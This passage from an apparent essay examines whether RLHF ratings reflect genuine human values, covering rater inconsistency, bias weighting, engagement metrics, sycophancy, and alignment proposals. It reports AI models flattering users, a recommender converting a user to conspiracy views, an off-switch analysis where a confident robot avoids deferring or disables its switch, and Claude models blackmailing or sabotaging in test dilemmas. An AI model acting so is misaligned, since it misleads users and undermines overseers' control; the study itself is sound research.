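| Measurement artefact | A result of confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not fully formed | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it, allowing for differences between people |

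Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks for whether a rating reflects a genuine preference. A rater with a genuine preference should score an item similarly at different times, in different wordings and in a different order, and should take similar positions on different items that involve the same value. These checks can't detect when raters consistently interpret a question in different ways. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who always takes it to mean "comforting" would both pass.

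The 44 cases do not show how common each kind of rating is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The scores alone also don't show which kind a case belongs to. The researchers classified a case as a non-attitude when they thought the content gave nobody a reason to prefer anything. That is a sensible assumption about greetings, but it may not be true of every rater. Someone could be equally happy with the greeting every time and not know whether "fine" means 50 or 100. Much RLHF data comes from asking people which of two responses is better, which avoids this problem, and rankings tend to be steadier than numbers.

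The researchers also report that a typical PRISM rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of the pairs with closely matching prompts. This figure probably overstates inconsistency, because the responses in a pair could differ even when the prompts matched. The researchers looked more closely at 135 inconsistent pairs with identical prompts, and only 65 had identical responses.

### No preference or a weak one?

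As with Converse's repeated interviews about policy, asking everyone twice can't distinguish a group with weak preferences from one in which a few people have firm preferences and the rest guess. Asking ten times would work better, because someone who chooses one of two responses 75% of the time would pick it about seven or eight times, a guesser would pick each about five times, and someone with a firm preference would pick the same one every time. But this works only if people forget their earlier answers, since a guesser who remembered the first answer and repeated it would appear to have a firm preference.

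Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who chooses one response over another in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that engineers can reasonably train on. Random errors average out, so whether a rater has a weak preference or none matters less for training than whether something irrelevant pushes many raters the same way.

A second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), has some evidence on this. Its 100 participants rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of these prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words.

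| Request | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app by reverse-engineering it | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| How to push a nuclear reactor's output up while overriding its safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

More than a fifth of raters gave very different scores to the two questions about the app, but their differences almost cancelled out. The differences on the two reactor prompts did not cancel out, so a system trained on these scores would learn to rate one wording as considerably less harmful. One rater scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. These prompts may not be quite equivalent, however, because the first mentions ignoring alarms and the second mentions maximising power output, which sounds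 more like ordinary engineering. It is hard to say how often wording shifts a whole group's answers, because there were only three pairs and one researcher decided what counted as equivalent.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by about 13 points out of 100. Their more detailed analysis supports smaller effects.

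Raters with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful than the other raters did. If the two groups are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by only half that difference, or about 6.6 points.

To reach a verdict on each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and counted the prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Drawing only from the consistent group, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (about 11%), and drawing only from the inconsistent group changed it on 11. The reported 18.6% appears to come from adding the two counts.

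The measure of inconsistency is also open to question. It compares how much a rater's scores vary across all the prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. It does not compare a rater's answers to the same prompt. Suppose one rater scores five self-harm prompts at 90, 95, 90, 100 and 95, and another scores them at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95. The first will probably look more consistent and has a higher average. But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so the second rater may have read them more carefully.

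This could explain part of the strong correlation (−0.65) that Ghafouri and colleagues found between inconsistency and harm ratings. Removing the "inconsistent" raters would then remove some people with clear but more permissive views. The researchers leave open whether this filtering produces better reward models. They also found that age, politics, education and other traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so companies can't avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

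### Influences that averaging does not remove

Stress might push many raters the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suspect that raters under sustained strain, perhaps from reading about abuse or self-harm for hours, come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and approval. If strained raters make 20% of the comparisons, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, that response's overall share rises by 3 points (0.20 × 15), say from 50% to 53%. Hiring more raters who work under the same conditions would not remove the shift.

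A proposed audit would check whether raters' choices drift during a session, which fatigue could also cause, or change as the share of distressing prompts rises. The idea that distressing prompts affect these choices is so far a hypothesis without data. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, not from people who compare chatbot responses. If the audit found drift, someone would still have to decide whether it was an error, because a rater who has spent the day reading about grief may be worse at judging computer code but better at judging what a grieving person wants to hear.

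Standard tests may miss such distortions. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in some of the pairs used to train reward models. Swapping 10% of pairs at random lowered the models' accuracy at predicting people's choices by only 0.9 percentage points, although the learned rewards had already changed measurably. In another test, swapping 30% of the pairs did slight damage when those pairs had a clear winner, but nearly destroyed the signal when they were the closest pairs. Raters' preferences are also likely to be weakest on close pairs.

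Wu also repeated the choice-blindness experiment with 50 people doing a standard rating task. They failed to notice 91% of 200 switches. This is weaker evidence against ratings than it seems, because the switches came after the raters had chosen, and a person can compare two paragraphs sensibly but soon forget which one they picked.

Even perfect ratings would not fully determine the reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from different language models on identical preference data. Those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships. Because the preference data was the same, the difference can't have come from the raters' values.

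### Giving less weight to biased comparisons

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, assume that raters do have true preferences and that biases sometimes hide them. Engineers usually give beta, the Boltzmann-rational model's measure of reliability, the same value for every comparison. Horter and colleagues set it separately for each one:

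beta = logistic(k(theta − D)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that a bias influenced the rater's choice. Theta is the value of D at which beta is a half, and k controls how sharply beta falls around that point. With k = 10 and theta = 0.5, beta is logistic(3), or about 0.95, when D is 0.2, and logistic(−3), or about 0.05, when D is 0.8.

Suppose three raters pick a wrong answer because of a bias and one picks the right answer. With beta fixed at 1, the best-fitting reward is 1.1 units higher for the wrong answer than for the right one, because a gap of 1.1 predicts that 75% of people will choose the wrong answer. If the judge assigns a D of 0.8 to each wrong choice and 0.2 to the right one, the single right vote outweighs the three wrong ones, and the best fit puts the right answer about 2.6 units ahead.

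Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger known biases, such as the gambler's fallacy and the temptation to continue a failing project because of money already spent. They simulated biased raters instead of collecting ratings from people. They marked the wrong answer as preferred in a chosen share of comparisons, then trained a language model on the results. Before this training, the model correctly answered 42.4% of the questions in the larger dataset.

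| Biased choices for each correct choice | Correct answers, beta fixed at 1 | Correct answers, beta adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The adjusted version did well even when most of the training data was wrong, and its score on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed. Its success depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. Compared with fixed beta, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by one point at most for the four that it recognised at close to chance.

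All of these questions have right answers, which the researchers used to choose k and theta and to correct the judge, as well as in the final test. To correct the judge, they used 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed its scores for biases where it tended to pick the wrong side. Questions of value often have no agreed answers to use in this way. In the coffee-mug experiment, a judge could treat either the sellers' prices or the choosers' as biased, and 20 labelled examples would only show which view the labeller held.

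Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism, but say they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for the gambler's fallacy but a weaker one for Allais's gambles, because seventy years of experiments have not settled whether the usual choices are irrational.

Consistency checks and bias weighting catch different problems, as three imaginary raters show.

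| Rater | Consistency checks | Bias weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 | Fails | Probably full weight, since no known bias is involved |
| Always says that tails is due after three heads | Passes | Little weight |
| Always prefers the response that flatters them | Passes | Depends on whether the judge counts a taste for flattery as a bias |

Engineers could combine the two methods to deal with the first two raters. The third rater is a practical problem for chatbot companies, and social media companies faced a version of it earlier.

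### Clicks that people do not endorse

Online services learn mostly from what people do, such as what they click on and how long they stay. In 2022, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published a model of a platform that wants to make its users happy but sees only this behaviour. In the model, users keep going on impulse while the content is tempting enough. When it no longer is, they decide deliberately whether to stay, knowing that impulse may keep them longer than they would like. The model treats the deliberate judgement as what the user really wants.

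As a simplified example of what can go wrong, suppose a woman gains 2 points of value from each minute she spends on posts she is glad to see and loses 1 point for each further minute of scrolling.

| Feed | Minutes she is glad of | Further minutes | Total time | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More tempting | 10 | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| More tempting still | 10 | 25 | 35 | −5 |
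| Better posts | 25 | 0 | 25 | 50 |

A platform can't tell from a user's 25-minute visit whether it was worth 5 points or 50 to her. If the platform keeps making the feed more tempting, her time rises from 10 minutes to 25. When it makes the feed more tempting still, she realises that opening the app will leave her worse off, and deletes it. Kleinberg and colleagues' full model also produces long sessions that users barely value, and engagement that grows steadily before users suddenly quit.

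The remedy depends on treating the deliberate judgement as correct. Infante and colleagues would ask why the woman's judgement when deciding whether to open the app should override her judgement while enjoying it, just as they asked why Joe's preference at the mirror should override his preference in the cafeteria. If she deletes the app and is still glad a month later, that is fairly good evidence that her deliberate judgement was right. But some people feel guilty about harmless fun, and their impulsive choices may be the better guide.

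Smitha Milli and colleagues compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter in 2023. For about 800 users, they collected the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm ranked highest and the latest tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about both sets. Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so engagement was some evidence of what they wanted. But they did not prefer the algorithm's political tweets, which were angrier and more hostile to the other side. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents.

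When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, hostile content became less common, but users might also have seen less from people they disagreed with. Someone who says they want fewer angry tweets may be expressing a considered value, giving the answer that sounds best, or avoiding criticism of their own side. Clicks and stated preferences differed in the audit, but we can't tell from it which is mistaken.

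### Is liking flattery a mistake?

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters its users too readily. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model praised people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

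User ratings affected both the training of OpenAI's GPT‑4o update and the decision to release it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it based on their response. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

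In experiments, people tend to rate agreement highly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. Some imagined being in a dispute that other people had judged to be their fault, and others discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. People whose actions the AI endorsed rated its responses 9–15% higher in quality than those whose actions it criticised, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They also became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

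These experiments had no neutral condition, so people may have disliked criticism more than they liked flattery. Other 2026 studies used different comparisons and found a more limited preference for flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic version and found that people, if anything, liked the sycophantic version slightly less. One explanation is that people like some agreement, and ordinary chatbots already provide about as much as they want.

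The data that companies train on also give mixed evidence. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human comparisons and found that the preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average. But the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate, and preferring a response that confirms a correct answer is different from preferring flattery.

When people do reward undeserved agreement, they may be mistaken about what serves their goals. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes that truthfulness is among the qualities people most often say they want from AI. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest" even when it only repeated their own view. If someone wants an honest opinion and mistakes agreement for honesty, their high rating is based on a false belief, as is an energy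 customer's choice of the wrong tariff.

The choice between three chatbots looks more like a real preference. People who picked the sycophantic one were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They seem to have wanted to feel understood and to have known roughly what they were choosing.

Researchers could separate these explanations by telling people that the AI would have agreed with them whatever they had done, then asking them to rate it again. People who wanted an honest opinion should lower their rating, while people who wanted company should not. The test would still miss people whose wishes depend on when they are asked, such as a man who enjoys the AI's praise during an argument but wishes a month later that somebody had stopped him.

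Regret of that kind does appear in real use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found lower ratings where there were signs that the conversation had distorted the user's value judgements or actions. Those signs often included expressions of regret, so the measure partly selected for dissatisfied users. The lower ratings also come only from people who realised within the conversation that something had gone wrong.

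If liking flattery is a mistake, engineers should give less weight to ratings that reward it, as Horter and colleagues do with other biases, or ask for ratings later, when people know how the advice turned out. If it is a preference, these corrections override what people want. A company that respects its users might instead let them choose how supportive the assistant should be. A friendlier tone would probably not let an assistant avoid flattery and still please its users. When Cheng and colleagues varied warmth separately from agreement, warmth made no significant difference to how highly people rated the responses, but people gave higher ratings to responses that told them they had done the right thing.

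Even if the taste for flattery is a genuine value, that would not settle how to train the assistant, because its advice also affects other people. In the experiments with real conflicts, flattery made the conversation more pleasant for the user but made the user less likely to apologize to the other person.

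## How alignment proposals use or avoid the assumption

Engineers who train an AI assistant on people's ratings have to decide whether the raters' preference for flattery is a mistake. Researchers have proposed other ways to align AI systems with people, and each relies on different assumptions about human values.

| Proposal | What the AI system should follow | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
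| Assistance games | A reward function that the person knows and the AI infers | The reward function stays fixed, and the AI's model of the person's errors is roughly right |
| Armstrong's synthesis | A utility function built from many small preferences | Questions can reveal these preferences without creating them |
| Norms for a role | Standards of good assistance | People can agree on the standards, even if their own wishes vary |
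| Moral graph | Values that people judge wiser for a given situation | People can recognise wiser values |
| Written constitution | Principles that the developer writes and explains | The writers have good judgement about how an AI should treat people |

### Deference in assistance games

Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced assistance games in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a robot earn the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function, so the robot has to learn it from what the person does. The reward function never changes during the game.

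Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether such a robot would let the person switch it off. The robot can carry out its plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the person decides whether to press the switch. Suppose it thinks the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, then

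value of waiting = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

Waiting is better than acting if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure the plan is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it should wait only if e is below 0.05. The more confident the robot is, the lower the person's error rate must be for it to defer to them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version for a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

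incentive to wait = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess.

Responsiveness is how much more likely the person is, on average, to allow a plan as the plan gets better. If the robot thinks the person presses the switch at random, responsiveness is zero and the robot gains nothing by waiting. If it thinks the person is the anti-optimiser from the cake example, responsiveness is negative and waiting makes things worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot sometimes should not defer, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less incentive to allow a shutdown if it is very sure what the person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

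The robot can only use its own estimate of e, which may be wrong. In the 60% example, if the person actually errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5. A robot that estimates e at 50% expects only 1 from waiting, so it acts immediately, and the average result is 2 instead of 5. If the person errs 70% of the time but the robot assumes they never err, it waits and the average result is −1, which is worse than switching itself off.

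If values are inseparable from biases, a robot can't correct its estimate of a person's values by watching them. For example, the pregnant woman planned to give birth without anaesthetic and then asked for it. A robot that models her request as weakness of will has a reason to ignore it, and the impossibility proofs imply that no further behaviour could refute its model. If values are unstable, a fixed reward function causes a different error. A robot that has watched a man give to his church for thirty years may treat his first refusal as a mistake when he has lost his faith.

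Designers can't avoid these problems by keeping the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They left the case where the robot has a wrong model of the person to future work. They also warned that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

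### Building values from partial preferences

Armstrong, who helped prove that behaviour fits every reward function, later proposed constructing a person's values instead of discovering them. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the plan as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring but people supply the assumptions. The plan starts from partial preferences, which are a person's mental comparisons of two situations that differ in one respect.

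| Step | Example | What the designer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Find partial preferences in the person's mental models | Being rich is better than being poor | That these mental comparisons count as preferences |
| Ask short hypothetical questions to bring out more | What the person would do if plants were conscious | Which questions are mild enough not to create the answer |
| Group similar preferences and extend them to new situations | Fear of mugging becomes a dislike of violence and theft | How far to extend them, and how much to discount answers about extreme cases |
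| Let preferences about preferences change the weights | Wanting to be more generous | How far such a wish can move a weight |
| Put everything on a common scale and add it up | An altruist with violent urges does charity work and plays aggressive games | How to compare strengths, and whether to add them at all |

Suppose the cake-eater's desire for cake has a weight of 5, her desire for fruit has a weight of 4, and she wishes she cared more about her health. If the designer lets that wish raise the weight on fruit by half, fruit outweighs cake, 6 to 5. If the wish can raise it by only a fifth, cake still outweighs fruit, 5 to 4.8.

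This method does not need to separate values from biases in advance. It treats a bias as, roughly, an influence that conflicts with the person's other preferences, so Savage's wish to obey his axioms would count against Gamble 4, while someone without that wish could keep it. Armstrong acknowledges the designer's role, calling the first decision in the table a normative assumption. He wants an adequate result rather than an elegant one, and hopes that different reasonable choices would all avoid disasters. This hope is plausible for outcomes almost everyone strongly opposes, such as an AI ending all human contact because relationships can be painful, but it is much less help to the doctor choosing between two treatments.

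Armstrong deals with change over time by describing a person's values only around a particular moment. Constructed preferences are harder to deal with. He acknowledges that questions can create preferences and keeps his questions short for that reason, but in the annoying-noise experiment a single short question shifted the prices people set.

### Values and biases from the same learning process

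*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of forum posts, describes values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that past rewards have strengthened and that particular situations activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives the example of someone whose brain registers a reward when a friend smiles. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. With repetition, these thoughts grow into a concern for friendship that similar situations activate.

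One of the posts argues that genes can't directly install values or biases that involve complex concepts. Each brain learns concepts such as family for itself, so genes can't specify in advance where in the brain those concepts will be. Genes can only set up simple rewards and a way of learning, and both values and biases have to develop from these.

If this is right, Joe's desire for cake at the counter and his concern for health at the mirror have the same kind of origin. Neither is a distortion of the other, and a scientist who searched his brain would not find a reward function with biases layered on top. An AI system that copied all of Joe's shards would copy both the craving and the concern for health.

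Values and biases may still be distinguishable even if they have a common origin. People acquire true and false beliefs through the same senses, and can often tell them apart by checking them against the world. To separate values from biases, Joe would need a different check, such as asking which influences he would choose to keep, and shard theory does not specify which check is right. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?*, also objects that the theory neglects top-down influences on learning, which may make values less tied to particular situations. For example, someone who resolves to be honest may stay honest in situations where honesty has never brought a reward.

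### People whose preferences the AI can change

An AI assistant can also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving a person a different reward function in each state of mind. In one example, Bob is either in his natural state or a conspiracy theorist. Each day the AI can show him conspiracy content, which makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob rates a day of this content at −100 in his natural state and at 100 as a conspiracy theorist. Suppose he rates a day without it at 0 in either state, and the AI plans three days, starting with Bob in his natural state.

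| Who judges | Show conspiracy content every day | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob judges all three days | −300 | 0 |
| Converted Bob judges all three days | 300 | 0 |
| Bob judges each day as he is when it starts | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |

An AI that maximises Bob's satisfaction at the time will convert him if it plans at least three days ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on long-run engagement have roughly this objective. An AI that maximises Bob's final judgement will convert him even if it plans only one day ahead. They compare this second objective to RLHF, since raters judge a response after reading it and the model can get higher ratings by flattering or misleading them.

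Carroll and colleagues examine six other objectives, most of which would leave the natural Bob alone.

| Objective | What the AI does to natural Bob | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Follow his initial judgement | Nothing | If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him one |
| Follow the judgements he would have had without the AI | Nothing | It can't help people improve on how they would have developed anyway |
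| Maximise his satisfaction without changing how his preferences develop | Nothing | It often permits only inaction |
| Consider only the next step | Nothing | It can favour clickbait, which pleases people now and disappoints them later |
| Follow one reward function chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose, as with coherent extrapolated volition |
| Act only if every possible Bob rates the result at least as high as inaction | Nothing | It often permits only inaction |

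Most people would side with the natural Bob, but the same numbers could describe a shy woman who dreads joining a choir and would love it after the first rehearsal. A friend who encouraged her to join would be helping her, yet a rule that requires every possible self to approve would forbid the encouragement. Carroll and colleagues also note that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the AI's influence seem desirable. So the reward functions alone aren't enough to distinguish manipulation from encouragement.

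Following someone's initial judgement can also change that person for the worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him after he comes to hate it.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how its actions would change them, so more data would not solve the problem they describe. Their examples prove that each objective they examine can fail, but not that it usually does. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which version of a person to serve.

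### Norms for an assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role instead of trying to match anyone's preferences. The paper accepts reward learning for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily trade time against comfort, but argues that a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant should admit that it doesn't know how a person's preferences carry over to new contexts, and should help someone facing a hard choice understand the options without pretending that one is better. It should also let people's values change without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others.

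An assistant of this kind could help Thoma's flat-hunter without assuming that she has a hidden ranking of the flats. The standards of good help could also stay the same while her wishes changed from month to month, just as a doctor's standards of care stay the same when patients change their minds.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already works partly this way. Engineers usually ask raters whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they want it for themselves. A rater could therefore enjoy a flattering response and still rate it as bad assistance.

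An assistant may still have to separate values from errors to follow these norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it might dissuade someone who wishes harm out of anger from acting against their better nature. To do this, it has to assume that the anger is not part of that better nature, as Yudkowsky did with Fred. It also has to distinguish acceptable changes in a person's values from manipulation, which is the difficulty in Bob's case.

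Somebody also has to decide whose judgements define the norms. In one example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. A majority vote would allow it, but the copyright holders might deserve a veto. Similarly, if most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their average judgement will be too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a harm affects most, partly because they tend to know more about it. This is reasonable, but it means deciding which people are reliable before counting their ratings.

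### Asking people which values are wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to let participants make that decision. They collect "values cards", which describe what people think is worth paying attention to in a given situation. Participants then judge whether one card is wiser than another for the same situation. These judgments form a moral graph, in which arrows lead from cards to wiser ones. For a parent asking how to discipline a child, for example, an arrow might lead from a card about obedience to one about understanding why the child misbehaves.

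The process was tested with 500 Americans on three divisive questions, including one about abortion. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and about as many thought the final graph was fair, even if the group had not judged their own value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest without anyone naming these people as experts.

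In a talk with the same title, Klingefjord argued that averaging or voting ignores how values depend on context and how people learn new ones in new situations. The moral graph allows for both, so it doesn't require values to be stable. But it relies on people to recognise which values are wiser, and participants can find a process fair even if they are bad at this. For example, Maya, the widow writing her will, might have drawn an arrow from family to charity or from charity to family, depending on which argument she heard first.

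### Written principles and the tests of training on them

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on written principles. In an early experiment, Anthropic (2023) invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and the company turned the results into 75 principles. Participants agreed about most statements but formed two distinct opinion groups.

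Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) explains the reasons for its principles, because Anthropic believes that a model needs to understand those reasons to act well in new situations. An earlier constitution was only a list of principles. Claude uses the 2026 document to generate training data, including conversations and rankings of possible responses.

Some of the principles, such as the ban on helping anyone build weapons that could cause mass casualties, do not depend on what users want. But the guidance on helping users relies on idealised values. Anthropic wants Claude to consider people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to accept only the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Carlsmith, who wrote significant parts of the document, argues that reasonable ways of reflecting can lead the same person to different values. The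 document also tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. This is easy to apply when someone wants working code and not a programming lesson, but harder when someone enjoys Claude's praise during an argument and would regret it a month later.

Claude's constitution does not settle philosophical disputes about ethics. According to a passage quoted in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic wants Claude to act in ways that people from many ethical traditions would recognise as sensible. Mowshowitz remarks that the constitution mentions ethics a lot, and he asks what ethics are.

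*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on such principles changes behaviour. It put older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could pursue their goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions after further training on different data. The amount of data is given in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

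| Further training | Amount of data | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples with more explicit ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

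The advice data worked as well as the largest set of examples, despite containing only a small fraction of the text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader test of misbehaviour. Claude rewrote each response in this data to fit the constitution, and misconduct rose to 19% when the researchers left out that step. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on the constitution also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

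These results suggest that explaining principles to a model can work better than only showing it correct behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations. The tests also rely on judgements that almost everyone shares, such as that blackmail is wrong, and these require no theory of hidden values. It would be much harder to test whether Claude correctly judges what a user would endorse on reflection, because researchers have no agreed answers to check its judgements against.

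A company that writes principles for its models still has to decide which human judgements to trust, for instance when its staff's views conflict with users' ratings. Outsiders can read a published constitution and object to it, which is an advantage over a learned reward function, where the same decisions are encoded in millions of numbers that are hard to interpret. The company then has to decide which objections to accept, and the objectors' views may also depend on the wording of the question or which argument they heard first.
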